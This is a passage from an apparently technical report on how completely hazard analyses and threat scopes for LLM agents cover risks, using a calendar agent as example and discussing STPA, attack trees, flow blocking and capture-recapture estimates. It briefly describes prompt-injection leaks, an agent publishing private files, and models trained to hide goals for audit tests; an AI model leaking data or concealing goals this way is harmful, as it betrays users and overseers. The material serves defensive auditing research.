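Tetteh and colleagues ran five language models on the same three systems: a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. The figures of 45 and 183 UCAs per system mentioned earlier are averages over these three, for GPT-4o (the lowest) and Claude Sonnet 4 (the highest). Since all five analysed the same systems, the spread comes from the language models. It also seems consistent across runs. When they repeated the runs with four of the models, the standard deviation was at most 12 percent of the mean in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system.

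In another experiment, Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design from a single 227-word description. GPT-4o's analysis had 48 UCAs and Claude Sonnet 4's had 248. The difference arises in the control structure. Because the code creates four slots per action, GPT-4o must have listed 12 actions there and Claude Sonnet 4 must have listed 62. Some of the 62 are probably finer divisions of the same action, so the gap overstates what GPT-4o missed. But both analyses were complete by construction, so an auditor who had only GPT-4o's table would find every cell filled and no sign that another model had listed five times as many actions.

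The lists of losses differ too, and the rest of the analysis depends on them. For the emergency brake, Claude Sonnet 4 listed 13 losses and Llama 3.3 listed seven. Tetteh and colleagues print four models' lists, all of which include deaths, damage and trouble with regulators. Three also include harm from the braking itself, such as whiplash or a rear-end collision, but Llama's does not. STPA ties every UCA to a loss, so Llama could fill every slot for the brake command and still have no loss that covers a whiplash injury.

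The description of the tool also limits the analysis. A version cut to 66 words did not mention that the tool compares the output of several models, and the resulting analysis contained nothing about comparing them properly. A 490-word version with more detail but no new components led to a fuller analysis.

Tetteh and colleagues scored the self-analyses against 21 principles for the analysis, such as considering interactions between components, and 8 for the machinery around it, such as logging every call to a model. This test produced the scores given earlier for a strong and a weaker pair of models. Those scores are weaker evidence of recall than they look, because the models' instructions already contained all 29 principles, and several of the 8 spelled out a UCA for the model to raise. With no principles in its instructions, the weaker pair scored 14 and 6 instead of 12 and 3. The stronger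 pair was not tested this way, so it is unknown how many principles it would have found unprompted.

In an early run by Tetteh and colleagues, coverage of the eight principles jumped to the maximum with the fullest instructions, but they report that the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. Over three repeats, the weaker pair's average number of UCAs fell from 143 with no instructions to 97 with the full set, even though the full set requires going through every control action systematically. Instructions to be thorough therefore don't seem to guarantee a longer list.

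### Contexts within a slot

Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, had already offered a way to handle slots that need more than one entry. Most control actions are unsafe only in certain contexts, so Thomas has a program list the contexts. Each context consists of one value for each variable the hazards refer to.

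For a train's door controller, the variables include whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is lined up with a platform. Each has two values, so the command to open the doors has eight contexts. Thomas merges them into five rows, because the platform doesn't always matter, and engineers then mark the hazardous ones. In one row the design requirements conflict, because if there is a fire on a moving train, it is dangerous both to open the doors and to keep them shut. The designers may therefore need to give passengers a way into the next car.

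For the calendar agent's `send_email`, the hazards from the first section suggest two variables:

| Does the email contain details its recipient has no right to see? | Has the calendar update succeeded? | Hazardous to send? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, H-1 |
| Yes | No | Yes, H-1 and H-2 |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes, H-2 |

Thomas argues that the generated list contains every hazardous control action if the hazards, controllers, actions, variables and values are right. Engineers then only have to remove the harmless entries, which Thomas calls "essentially a trimming exercise". This suits reviewers because they have an entry to judge for every combination.

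This table misses hazards that need another column. Suppose the agent tells a colleague that the user has an appointment at noon, and in a second email, about a late arrival, gives the address the user will be coming from. Each email is harmless alone, so both fall in the third row, but the colleague can identify the clinic from the two together. A column for what the recipient already knows would catch this. But every two-valued column doubles the number of rows, so a team will stop well before ten columns, which would give 1,024 rows for each action.

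Thomas derives the variables from the hazards, so a gap in the list of hazards leaves a gap in the table. In Thomas's example, leaving the doors shut at a platform counts as harmless, but Thomas notes that it would be hazardous if the analysis included inconvenience to passengers.

### What complete requirements are

Software engineers had the same problem when they tried to list everything a program must do. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, tells practitioners that to a certain extent they can't be sure their requirements are complete, but that a partial answer helps. Much of the work on partial answers concerns software that controls machines.

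Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, defined criteria for finding errors in the requirements of such software. They treat the software as a state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them when inputs arrive. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, puts the original number of criteria at 26 and reports that it has since grown to about 60. Engineers have used them on radar systems and on the Japanese module of the space station. They found the criteria useful for catching serious flaws but awkward to apply as a checklist. Three of them deal with unexpected inputs:

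1. Every state has a defined response to every possible input.
2. The conditions for leaving a state together cover every case.
3. Every state has a defined response if no input arrives for a given time.

These rules produce hazards for the calendar agent straight away. Take the state in which the agent has proposed to move Bob's meeting and is waiting for the user's answer. The third rule makes the developer decide what happens if the user never replies. For the second rule, suppose the developer has written two conditions: move the meeting if the user approves and the new time is free, and leave it alone if the user refuses. Writing A for "the user approves" and F for "the new time is free", the conditions cover

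(A ∧ F) ∨ ¬A

This formula is false when the user approves but someone has taken the new time by then, which means the agent has no defined response to that case. A program can find this gap without any information about calendars.

Leveson warns that engineers who follow these rules may still fail to write down every assumption about the environment, or a response to everything it can produce. Leveson thinks the only truly complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself, so engineers should aim for one that is sufficiently complete, meaning that it separates acceptable from unacceptable designs on the points they care about. Even this is harder for agents than for process controllers, because an agent's inputs are sentences. A specification might give responses to yes, no, silence and "anything else", and a user's answer of "fine, but ask Bob first" would be covered only by the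 last.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), explained what the software's surroundings have to do with completeness. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a course, gives their definitions of three kinds of statement:

- A requirement (R) expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- Domain knowledge (K) describes the world as it is regardless of the software.
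- A specification (S) describes behaviour that programmers can build directly.

The specification is adequate if it and the domain knowledge together imply the requirement:

K, S ⊢ R

For the calendar agent, suppose R is "only people who attend a meeting learn its details," S is "the agent sends a meeting's details only to the addresses on that meeting's attendee list," and K is "each address on the list belongs to one attendee." R follows from S and K. If one of the addresses is a mailing list for the whole department, K is false, and the whole department receives the details even though the proof is still valid and the agent does exactly what S prescribes.

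According to *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), a specification should contain enough information for someone to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. This is convenient for the programmer, but an auditor could test the agent against S and pass it without checking the assumptions about the environment in K. A threat scope should therefore also list those assumptions and what would happen if each were false.

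#### Software that checks for gaps

Software can look for gaps within a written requirement more easily than for requirements that are missing. The tool of Tetteh and colleagues runs eight automatic checks on a finished analysis. They flag vague words such as "adequate" and "timely", and constraints that don't name who is responsible. Another check rejects overconfident wording, including the word "complete". Doshi and colleagues require the calendar agent to notify attendees promptly but set no time limit. A check for vague words could prompt the team to write "within one minute", but if the team had forgotten to require notices at all, the check would not reveal it.

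*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* divides the work differently. People write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The language model receives all of this, including an image of the diagram, and proposes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, 50 per request in the experiments. An engineer then discards the wrong ones and adds others.

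This arrangement keeps the language model's omissions from affecting the control structure. But the engineer sets the number of unsafe control actions in advance, so the model can produce all 50 without covering every control action. One of the developers' two research questions was how many of the model's suggestions an engineer would accept, which measures precision rather than recall. An audit team could combine the two designs by having people draw the control structure and code create the slots.

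### Attack trees that cover every path

A tree has no slots to fill in, so nothing shows when a branch is missing. Thomas gives the example of a fault tree for a real air-traffic system that omits the possibility that the controller doesn't notice an alert. Strict rules for drawing trees don't solve this. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018) formalises attack trees for a proof-checking program, but its rules for splitting a goal into sub-goals concern only the form of the tree. They don't guarantee that the detailed attack is possible if the general one is, or the reverse.

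To find out whether a tree covers every attack, we need something to compare it with. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, compare it with a system model that lists the possible states of the system and the steps between them. A goal consists of a starting condition and an end condition, and a path is a sequence of states that leads from one to the other. A goal's sub-goals cover it completely if

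paths(goal) ⊆ paths(sub-goals, combined by AND or OR)

so that every way of reaching the goal in the system model falls under the sub-goals. Audinot and colleagues call this the Over-Match property and recommend it for defenders. The reverse property, Under-Match, requires that everything under the sub-goals really does reach the goal. It is enough for someone who only wants to find one weakness. An audit needs Over-Match, because a tree without it may lack a branch.

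In their example, a burglar wants to reach a safe in the inner room of a building without appearing on camera. The tree has two branches at the top. The burglar climbs in through the inner room's window if it is open, and otherwise goes through two locked doors and switches off the camera on the way. In their system model, these two branches cover every path.

Audinot and colleagues then add a roof window to the system model and restrict both branches of the tree to cases where it is closed. The burglar can now climb in through the open roof window, a path in neither branch, so the check fails. But it can fail only because the system model includes the roof window. If a real building has a roof window that nobody modelled, the first tree still passes the check even though a burglar could get in through that window.

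The attack tree for the calendar agent can have the same fault. Suppose the system model allows private details to reach an outsider in only four ways: the agent obeys a planted instruction, the agent mentions them in a notice, someone steals the password, or a participant talks. The tree in the first section covers all four. Now suppose a screen outside the meeting room displays the description of each booking, and when the agent moves Bob's meeting, it writes the reason in the booking's description. Anyone who walks past can read about the medical appointment. The tree misses this route even though it is complete for the system model.

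Over-Match is also easy to satisfy in a useless way. A branch labelled "the outsider gets the details by any other means" makes an OR node complete, but nobody can write a test for it. A weak "not applicable" in a slot has the same effect.

Computing time also limits the check. For OR nodes, and for steps in a fixed order, the time a program needs grows moderately with the size of the system model. Audinot and colleagues have no such guarantee for AND nodes, whose sub-goals the attacker can pursue in any order. They also assume that somebody has already built the system model. They write that, in practice, experts base their trees on example scenarios and rarely know everything about the system, so a perfect match is often too much to expect.

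### An exhaustive check of the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their own calendar agent. They first turned their two requirements into rules that a program can evaluate. One rule says that event details must not be shared with people who don't attend the event, and forbids any `send_email` call containing data that its recipient should not see. The other requires the agent to follow every `update_event` call directly with one `send_email` call to each attendee.

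They then described the tools, the messages and their privacy labels in Alloy, a language for logical models. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an external email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

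Up to its step limit, the search is more thorough than any number of test conversations because it checks every sequence. But it would miss a leak that needs more steps. The analyser also checks only for hazards that somebody has written as a formula. Doshi and colleagues' main example is private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. If nobody writes a formula for a calendar that differs from what the user agreed to, the analyser can't report that hazard.

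Turning a requirement into a rule can lose part of the requirement. Doshi and colleagues require the agent to notify attendees of every change, but their rule only counts emails. An agent that emails every attendee but leaves out the new time would satisfy the rule.

The check would also miss the screen outside the meeting room. The agent needs `update_event` to move meetings, so the developer has to authorise that tool to handle event details. When the agent copies the reason into the description of Bob's meeting, it sends private data to an authorised tool, which that definition does not count as a leak.

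### Blocking what nobody has approved

Doshi and colleagues also propose a defence that could work against hazards nobody has listed. A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call before it runs and apply four kinds of rule to flows, meaning sequences of tool calls and the data that passes between them:

| Rule | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies a flow | Private data may not go into an email |
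| Mustlist | Requires a flow | Every update leads to an email to each attendee |
| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking | The first notice to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | An email that would include private information |

They don't specify what happens to a flow that appears under none of the four. If the program allows such flows, a forgotten hazard remains unblocked. If the program denies them or asks the user, the developer has to list only what the agent should do, which is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong.

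Denial by default would also make reviewing easier, because a reviewer can question every permission listed on an allowlist, while a hazard missing from a threat scope isn't there to question. The calendar agent's three tools form nine ordered pairs, if a tool can also follow itself. If a developer adds a fourth tool that posts to the office chat, there are 16 pairs, and the seven new ones stay blocked until someone approves them, even if nobody updates the hazard list. The same default might have stopped the GitHub attack mentioned in the first section, in which an agent read private files and published them. The developer would not have needed to know about prompt injection, as long as they had no reason to allow that flow.

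An auditor could test such a system without a list of hazards. A program can generate every flow up to a chosen length that is not on the allowlist, try each one and check that the call fails.

But the email about the medical appointment uses a flow that the agent needs, because it has to read events and then send emails to tell people when an event moves. The harm depends on which details it passes on, so the program also needs labels on the data. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool supplier label its data as private or public and say whether the data identifies a person. A supplier can also answer "unsure", which sends the question to the user. If a supplier labels event titles as public, the program would allow the leak. A strict rule that everything derived from private data is also private could block harmless notices, because every notice the agent writes after reading the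 calendar might count as private.

Denying flows can't prevent harm from inaction either, and may cause it. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks `send_email` after `list_events`. This agent must list events to find a clash, so the policy would stop it from notifying anyone. A mustlist rule can require the notices, but only if someone has already thought of missing notices as a hazard.

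Asking about every unlisted flow would soon tire the user. Doshi and colleagues cite research showing that people who receive too many security prompts stop paying attention to them, so they want prompts only where a decision could lead to an actual loss. A developer again needs a hazard analysis to identify those decisions. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the intercepting program when they wrote the paper, but they planned to measure how many risky interactions it covers and how many prompts it produces.

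The proposal still reduces how much depends on the list. If a team forgets to list a way for data to escape through an unapproved flow, the program blocks the flow anyway. The team has to find harms that use approved flows and harms from actions the agent fails to take, so an audit of a restricted agent should concentrate on these.

### What structure guarantees

| Method | What has to be right first | What the method then guarantees |
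|---|---|---|
| Slots for UCAs | Controllers and control actions | An entry or an excuse for each of the four types |
| Context tables | Hazards, control actions, variables and their values | A row for every hazardous combination of those values |
| Rules for unexpected inputs | States and possible inputs | A defined response to each input and to silence |
| Over-Match for attack trees | The attacker's goal and the system model | A branch for every modelled path to the goal |
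| Alloy check | Rules, labels and formulas for the hazards | No sequence within the limit that breaks a rule |
| Denial by default | The allowlist and interception of every call | No unlisted flow without a person's approval |

No method in the table supplies its own entry in the middle column, but those entries are short. The calendar agent has three losses, three hazards and five control actions. People can argue over these eleven items more carefully than over twenty filled slots and the constraints that follow from them.

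Ordinary code can catch some omissions. Agents have an advantage over aircraft because their tools come with declarations that a program can read. The program can compare the declared tools with the control structure and report any tool that has no slots, which would have caught the missing entry for `list_events`. It cannot detect that the user's confirmations are missing, or a loss that nobody named, or a screen in the corridor that someone who works in the office would know about.

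That person should write down the losses and sketch the control structure before looking at the finished table. Leveson describes experiments in which people who worked from an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people who had none. In one, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff left parts out of fault trees, and both experts and novices failed to consider what was missing. If two people make their sketches separately, the overlap can also help estimate how much both have missed.

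## How the number of missing hazards can be estimated

A table can have every cell filled and still lack hazards, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the table to estimate how many are missing. They can map the list to a published checklist, compare it with a list that someone else made independently, plant hazards to see whether the analysis finds them, or repeat the analysis until it produces no new entries. Any of these checks can give a good result even when many hazards are missing.

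### Mapping the list to OWASP's categories

The auditor assigns each entry in the threat scope to a category in a published list and looks for categories that stay empty. For agents, auditors usually use one of OWASP's lists.

Developers of security benchmarks describe their coverage in the same way. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,047 recorded agent sessions for testing software that detects attacks. The sessions are mapped to 25 OWASP categories, 10 for applications built on language models and 15 for agents. They cover 11 categories fully and three partially. The other 11, including misinformation and training-data poisoning, are absent.

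An empty category is useful because it gives the team a question to ask. If nothing in the calendar agent's scope falls under misinformation, someone may ask whether the agent could give Bob the wrong time.

A category with entries is weaker evidence about whether hazards are missing. King and colleagues count the disclosure of sensitive information as covered, because in some sessions the agent reads passwords or sends data to an attacker's server. In all their attacks, however, somebody has tampered with a tool, planted an instruction or asked for something harmful. The email about the medical appointment belongs to the same category, but none of the attacks resembles it. A team could mark the category as covered without ever testing an ordinary notice like that email.

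The mapping is even less informative if the model had the checklist when it wrote the list. STRIDE GPT gives its model OWASP's ten agentic risks in advance, so the resulting list will probably include hazards from most of those categories even if it misses many others.

### OWASP's list against 6,639 incidents

The checklist may also be wrong about what matters. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert vote behind OWASP's August 2026 list with a record of real incidents. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the project that publishes the list. In the vote, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson collected 6,639 usable incident records, used three language models to sort them into the same 20 risks, and corrected the counts for the models' estimated error rates.

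The two rankings agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.20. Its 90 percent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with no real agreement at all. These five risks differed most:

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning of an agent's memory | 4 | 16 |
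| Attacks through tool interfaces | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

The incident ranks are imprecise, and the one for prompt injection could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 18. Lambros and Wilson also give reasons why the two sides could differ without either being wrong. Developers actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and reach the public record. Attacks on memory are too new to have produced many reports. Misinformation ranks high partly because the records include many deepfakes, which could equally be classified under other headings.

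The comparison tests the order of the list, not its completeness. The 2,394 records that fit none of the 20 risks, more than a third of the total, bear more directly on completeness. Lambros and Wilson explain that their search terms also brought in harms such as mistaken facial recognition and biased hiring software, which are not security flaws in language models. That is a fair reason to leave them off a security list, but an audit starts from losses. An agent that screens job applicants could discriminate against some of them without any security flaw, so its auditors would need to consider a hazard that this list deliberately excludes.

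The incident record also has gaps, because it contains only what somebody noticed and made public. Of its 6,639 records, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities. The leak to Bob's colleagues would probably never appear in such a database, since both tools worked as their developers intended.

Sorting entries into categories is also error-prone. Of the records that the models labelled as prompt injection, 93 percent belonged there, compared with 13 percent of those they labelled as weaknesses in vector databases. One person checked 1,200 records to measure this and overruled the models' majority on 553. If an audit team lets a model sort the entries, a category may look covered because of an entry that belongs elsewhere.

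### Estimating from the overlap of two searches

Biologists have a way to count animals they can't see. Geer (2015) explained it to security specialists with the example of frogs in a pond. You catch some frogs, mark them and let them go. Later you catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If the marked frogs have mixed evenly with the others, their share of the second batch should match their share of the whole pond:

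m / n₂ = n₁ / N,  so  N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of marked frogs in the second, and N is the estimated number of frogs in the pond. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula, and the general method is called capture-recapture. For a threat scope, two analysts each list the hazards, and those on both lists correspond to the marked frogs.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992, when Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, treating the defects each inspector found in a document as one catch. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out, nobody knew how many defects those documents really contained, so there was no true count to check the estimates against. Inspectors use the estimate to decide whether to stop. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance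 Effectiveness* (2014) explains that if most defects were found by only one inspector each, many probably remain, and if several inspectors found the same ones, few do. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the same idea to software that many outside workers test at once, where a manager has to decide when to end the testing.

#### How many weaknesses did forty testers miss?

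The penetration testers described earlier provide real numbers. The group with a language model found 104 weaknesses, the group without one found 62, and 46 were common to both:

N = 104 × 62 / 46 ≈ 140

Together the groups found 120 weaknesses, so about 20 of the estimated 140 would remain unfound. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives about the same total, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 125 to 155.

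We can check this estimate against the 22 findings the coding agent made on its own. Yu and colleagues' full catalogue has 128 distinct weaknesses, including eight that neither group found, so the agent must have found those eight. If 20 of 140 weaknesses were still undiscovered and the agent's findings were a random draw, about three of the 22 would have been new (22 × 20 / 140). The chance of eight or more being new would be less than 1 percent.

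Treating the 120 known weaknesses as one catch and the agent's 22 as another, with 14 in common, gives a higher figure:

N = 120 × 22 / 14 ≈ 189

By this estimate, about 60 weaknesses remain undiscovered. One run is weak evidence, and the agent spent much of its time on a single application, where it may have found things that people didn't bother with. Still, 189 is well above the interval of 125 to 155. That interval accounts for chance in the two catches, but not for the possibility that both groups tended to miss the same weaknesses.

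#### Shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the other list. This assumption fails whenever some hazards are harder to find than others. In the penetration test, for example, 24 of the 40 people never reached the inner zones, so they could not find the weaknesses there.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 50 are obvious and 50 are obscure. Two analysts, working separately, each have a 90 percent chance of finding any given obvious hazard and a 10 percent chance of finding any given obscure one. Each finds about 50 hazards, and about 41 are on both lists. The formula estimates the total as 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The two lists together contain about 59 hazards, so the analysts would conclude that about two are missing, when about 41 are.

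Two runs of the same model are a particularly poor pair because they can overlook the same hazards. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) planted five defects in a small set of instructions for cooperating agents and had models from four companies look for them, three times each. Grok 4.3 found the same four defects in all three runs. An auditor who put any two of those runs into the formula would get 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 and wrongly conclude that nothing was missing. Two different models may also overlook the same hazards, though to a lesser extent.

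Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how misleading a poor pair can be. The task was to estimate how many actions an agent had taken when every log had lost some of them. In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run, and shut down the programs that pass log entries along. Because the true number of actions was known, Theodoro could check whether each 95 percent interval contained it.

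Two of the records were ordinary activity logs, which lost entries during the same outages. The interval calculated from them contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Theodoro then compared the activity logs with a record of the state in which the agent had left its surroundings. This record misses actions that the agent later undid, but outages don't affect it. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many of them close to times when the laptop slept or ran low on battery. If they all count as failures, the figure is 269 of 300.

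An auditor can apply this to threat scopes by taking the second list from a different kind of evidence. Two lists that models draft from the same system description can miss the same hazards. A list of problems found in the agent's transcripts or in user complaints doesn't depend on that description.

Even a good pair can give a wrong estimate. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. When the extra loss reached a fifth, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95 percent to 19 percent. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an auditor could not have detected the problem from the estimate alone. Theodoro therefore recommends reviewing how the records are produced, which for hazard lists means asking who wrote each one and what they had read.

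#### Wrong entries and bad matches

Invalid entries make the estimate too high. If one list is complete and correct but only half the entries on the other are valid, the formula gives twice the true number, because the invalid entries lengthen the second list but never match anything on the first. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* derives the general rule that the estimate in this case is too high by a factor of 1 / precision, where precision is the valid share of the second list. At the 37 percent validity of the best HAZOP worksheets described earlier, the factor would be 2.7. Someone therefore has to remove invalid entries before counting. Yu and colleagues did this by accepting only weaknesses that a tester had demonstrated.

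The estimate depends just as much on how entries are matched. If differences in wording had hidden 11 of the 46 shared weaknesses, the estimate would have risen from 140 to 184. Matching too generously lowers the estimate. An entry such as "email goes to the wrong person" could match both a message to the wrong Bob and a message to a mailing list, and counting those as one hazard inflates the overlap. In one of Theodoro's simulated environments, several actions did the same thing, and matching log entries by what the action did cut the share of correct intervals from 95 to 40 percent. Log entries can include identification numbers that prevent this, but hazards have none, so people need to check the matches.

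### Planting hazards

Auditors can also create hazards themselves and count how many the analysis finds. If it finds f of p planted hazards, its recall on them is f / p. Assuming that it finds natural hazards at the same rate,

total natural hazards ≈ natural hazards found × p / f

Anthropic tested its auditing agents this way in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Researchers trained models to have particular faults, then ran the agents on those models. One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

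Ten planted faults are too few for a precise estimate. If an analysis finds 7 of the 10, the 95 percent interval for its true detection rate is about 35 to 93 percent. If it also finds 28 natural hazards, the estimated total would be 40, with 12 missing. At the ends of the interval, the number missing would be about 2 or 52.

Planting a known problem works better for comparing audit methods. Another of Anthropic's agents had to find a goal that researchers had trained a model to conceal. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Agents can repeat such a test because they start afresh each time, whereas human auditors know the answer after one attempt.

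For a threat scope, auditors plant the fault in the system's description. The auditors of the calendar agent could replace one attendee's address with a mailing list's, or add a screen outside the meeting room that shows each booking's description. They would then give the model the altered documents and check whether it lists the resulting hazard. Someone who will not judge the results should choose the faults, and the team has to remove the planted faults from the final scope.

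#### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Anthropic warns that its implanted behaviours may differ from those that arise in real models. If the implanted behaviours are easier to find, the measured recall will be too high.

Calboreanu's work suggests how large the difference could be. The main part of the study was an audit of a working system of seven agents, whose instructions fill 7,152 lines across eight files. Claude agents found 51 defects in it over nine rounds, only 15 of them in the first. The miniature version with five planted defects had 114 lines. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five in every run, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in two of three runs. Anyone who had tested the method only on the miniature might have expected one round to be enough for the real system. The comparison isn't fair, because the agents read one file at a time in the early rounds on the real system,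 and Calboreanu cautions against extrapolating from the miniature's numbers.

The number of planted faults also affects the result. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave models program files with one to nine vulnerabilities each. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B found 94 percent of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file and 46 percent when there were nine. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 70 to 15 percent. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues called this effect count bias and built a set of 20,000 files to measure it. If the same effect occurs with hazard lists, planting a single fault in a short, clean description gives a score that is too high. But if many are planted, the model might list those and stop before it reaches the natural hazards.

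Real faults are better to plant than invented ones. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture by putting 15 to 29 real defects back into each document, so they knew the total without having to invent errors. An agent's developers could do the same by restoring a permission they had to withdraw or a tool description that misled the agent. Unpublished faults are preferable, because famous ones may be in a model's training data. But every planted fault belongs to a kind that somebody already knows about, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find kinds nobody has thought of.

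### Stopping when new runs add nothing

A less demanding approach is to repeat the analysis until it stops turning up new hazards, a point researchers call saturation. Statistics can make this stopping rule more exact. Suppose a share p of runs would add something new. The chance that n runs in a row add nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. So after n runs with nothing new, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/n of future runs would add anything. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this "rule of three" to decide when to stop collecting an agent's conversations. For a limit of 2 percent, collection stops after 150 conversations in a row with nothing new.

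The rule requires choosing n in advance, and the count restarts if the source of the runs changes. For a threat scope, the source includes the model, the prompt and the system description.

Another measure uses the hazards seen only once. If the pooled lists contain many of these, more hazards probably remain to be found. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of defects seen exactly once by the total number of sightings to estimate the chance that the next sighting will be of a new defect. In simulations where the true chance was known, the estimate was on average slightly too high, which is safer than too low. With 25 sightings, the estimate was 29.3 percent and the true figure was 27.7 percent.

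Both measures predict what more runs of the same kind would produce, so they can't count hazards that such runs never produce. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arithmetic for models that list possible explanations. A model that includes an item in 1 percent of its answers needs about 300 answers to have a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once. If the probability is zero, no number of answers is enough. *HypoSpace* also tested models on puzzles whose valid answers were all known. As the number of valid answers grew, the models tended to repeat a small group of them, even when most of their answers were correct.

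#### A list that saturates at two-thirds

Suppose the calendar agent has 24 hazards. Sixteen involve a single tool, and the model lists each of these in half its runs, at random. The other eight arise from two tools together, and the model never lists them. The expected results are:

| Run | New hazards | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
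| 10 | 0.02 | 15.98 |

By the tenth run the list has stopped growing at 16 of the 24 hazards, and further runs would only strengthen the impression that it is complete. Capture-recapture on the first two runs also underestimates the total. Each run lists eight hazards and four appear in both, so the estimate is 8 × 8 / 4 = 16.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports something close to a zero probability of finding certain kinds of vulnerability. In reviews of program code, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the reference cases of SQL injection and several other classes of vulnerability, but none of the cases of insecure data transport or cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Snyk sells a code scanner and used its findings as the reference, so some of the model's omissions may be the scanner's false alarms.

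Calboreanu's nine rounds show how a change in procedure can end an apparent plateau. They found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. A team that stopped after the first round with fewer than three would have stopped after the fourth, having found 37 of the 51 defects. The five defects Calboreanu rated most serious all appeared in the fourth round or later, once the auditing model had begun to read several files together. In one of them, an agent wrote a field called `priority_score` and the next agent expected `fix_priority`, so the tasks might have gone unsorted without an error message. A model that reads one file at a time can't detect such a mismatch, however often it repeats the review. Repairs made between rounds may also have introduced some of the later defects.

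Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends that others wait for two in a row. A second clean round gives some protection against an unlucky run, but not against a blind spot if both rounds use the same prompt and files. Exact repetition can also produce a plateau by itself. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), ten repeats of a fixed set of attacks gave the same count each time, and results varied only after the attacks were reworded.

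### Which combination is most informative

Repeated runs are still a sensible first step, because they collect all the hazards that one model can list from one prompt. The auditor can then compare the pooled list with one written by a person who has worked with the agent and has not seen the model's entries.

In the example with 24 hazards, suppose this person finds half of each kind, which makes eight single-tool hazards and four that involve two tools. The model's pooled list has 16 hazards, the person's has 12, and they share eight:

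N = 16 × 12 / 8 = 24

The estimate is now correct. The two lists together contain 20 hazards, so the auditor knows that about four are missing. But suppose the person also tends to overlook hazards that involve two tools and finds only one of the eight. The person's list then has nine entries, the formula gives 16 × 9 / 8 = 18, and the auditor concludes that one hazard is missing when seven are.

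Planted hazards can help tell these cases apart. The auditor plants several of each kind and scores the model and the person separately. If both find most of the single-tool hazards and almost none of the others, the estimate of 18 is too low, and the team knows where to search. The most useful kinds to plant are those that models are suspected of omitting, such as actions not taken and slow effects through memory. OWASP's categories can suggest other kinds.

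For most audits, the best two checks are therefore to have a person list hazards separately and to test the analysis on planted hazards sorted by kind. Both take people's time, but even a small version is more useful than another fifty runs of the same prompt. Once people have removed invalid entries and checked the matches, the main remaining error usually makes the estimate too low, so the audit report should present it as a minimum. The report should also give results by kind, for example that the analysis found nine of ten planted hazards involving one tool and one of ten involving two.

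## Whether a second pass or a second model finds what the first missed

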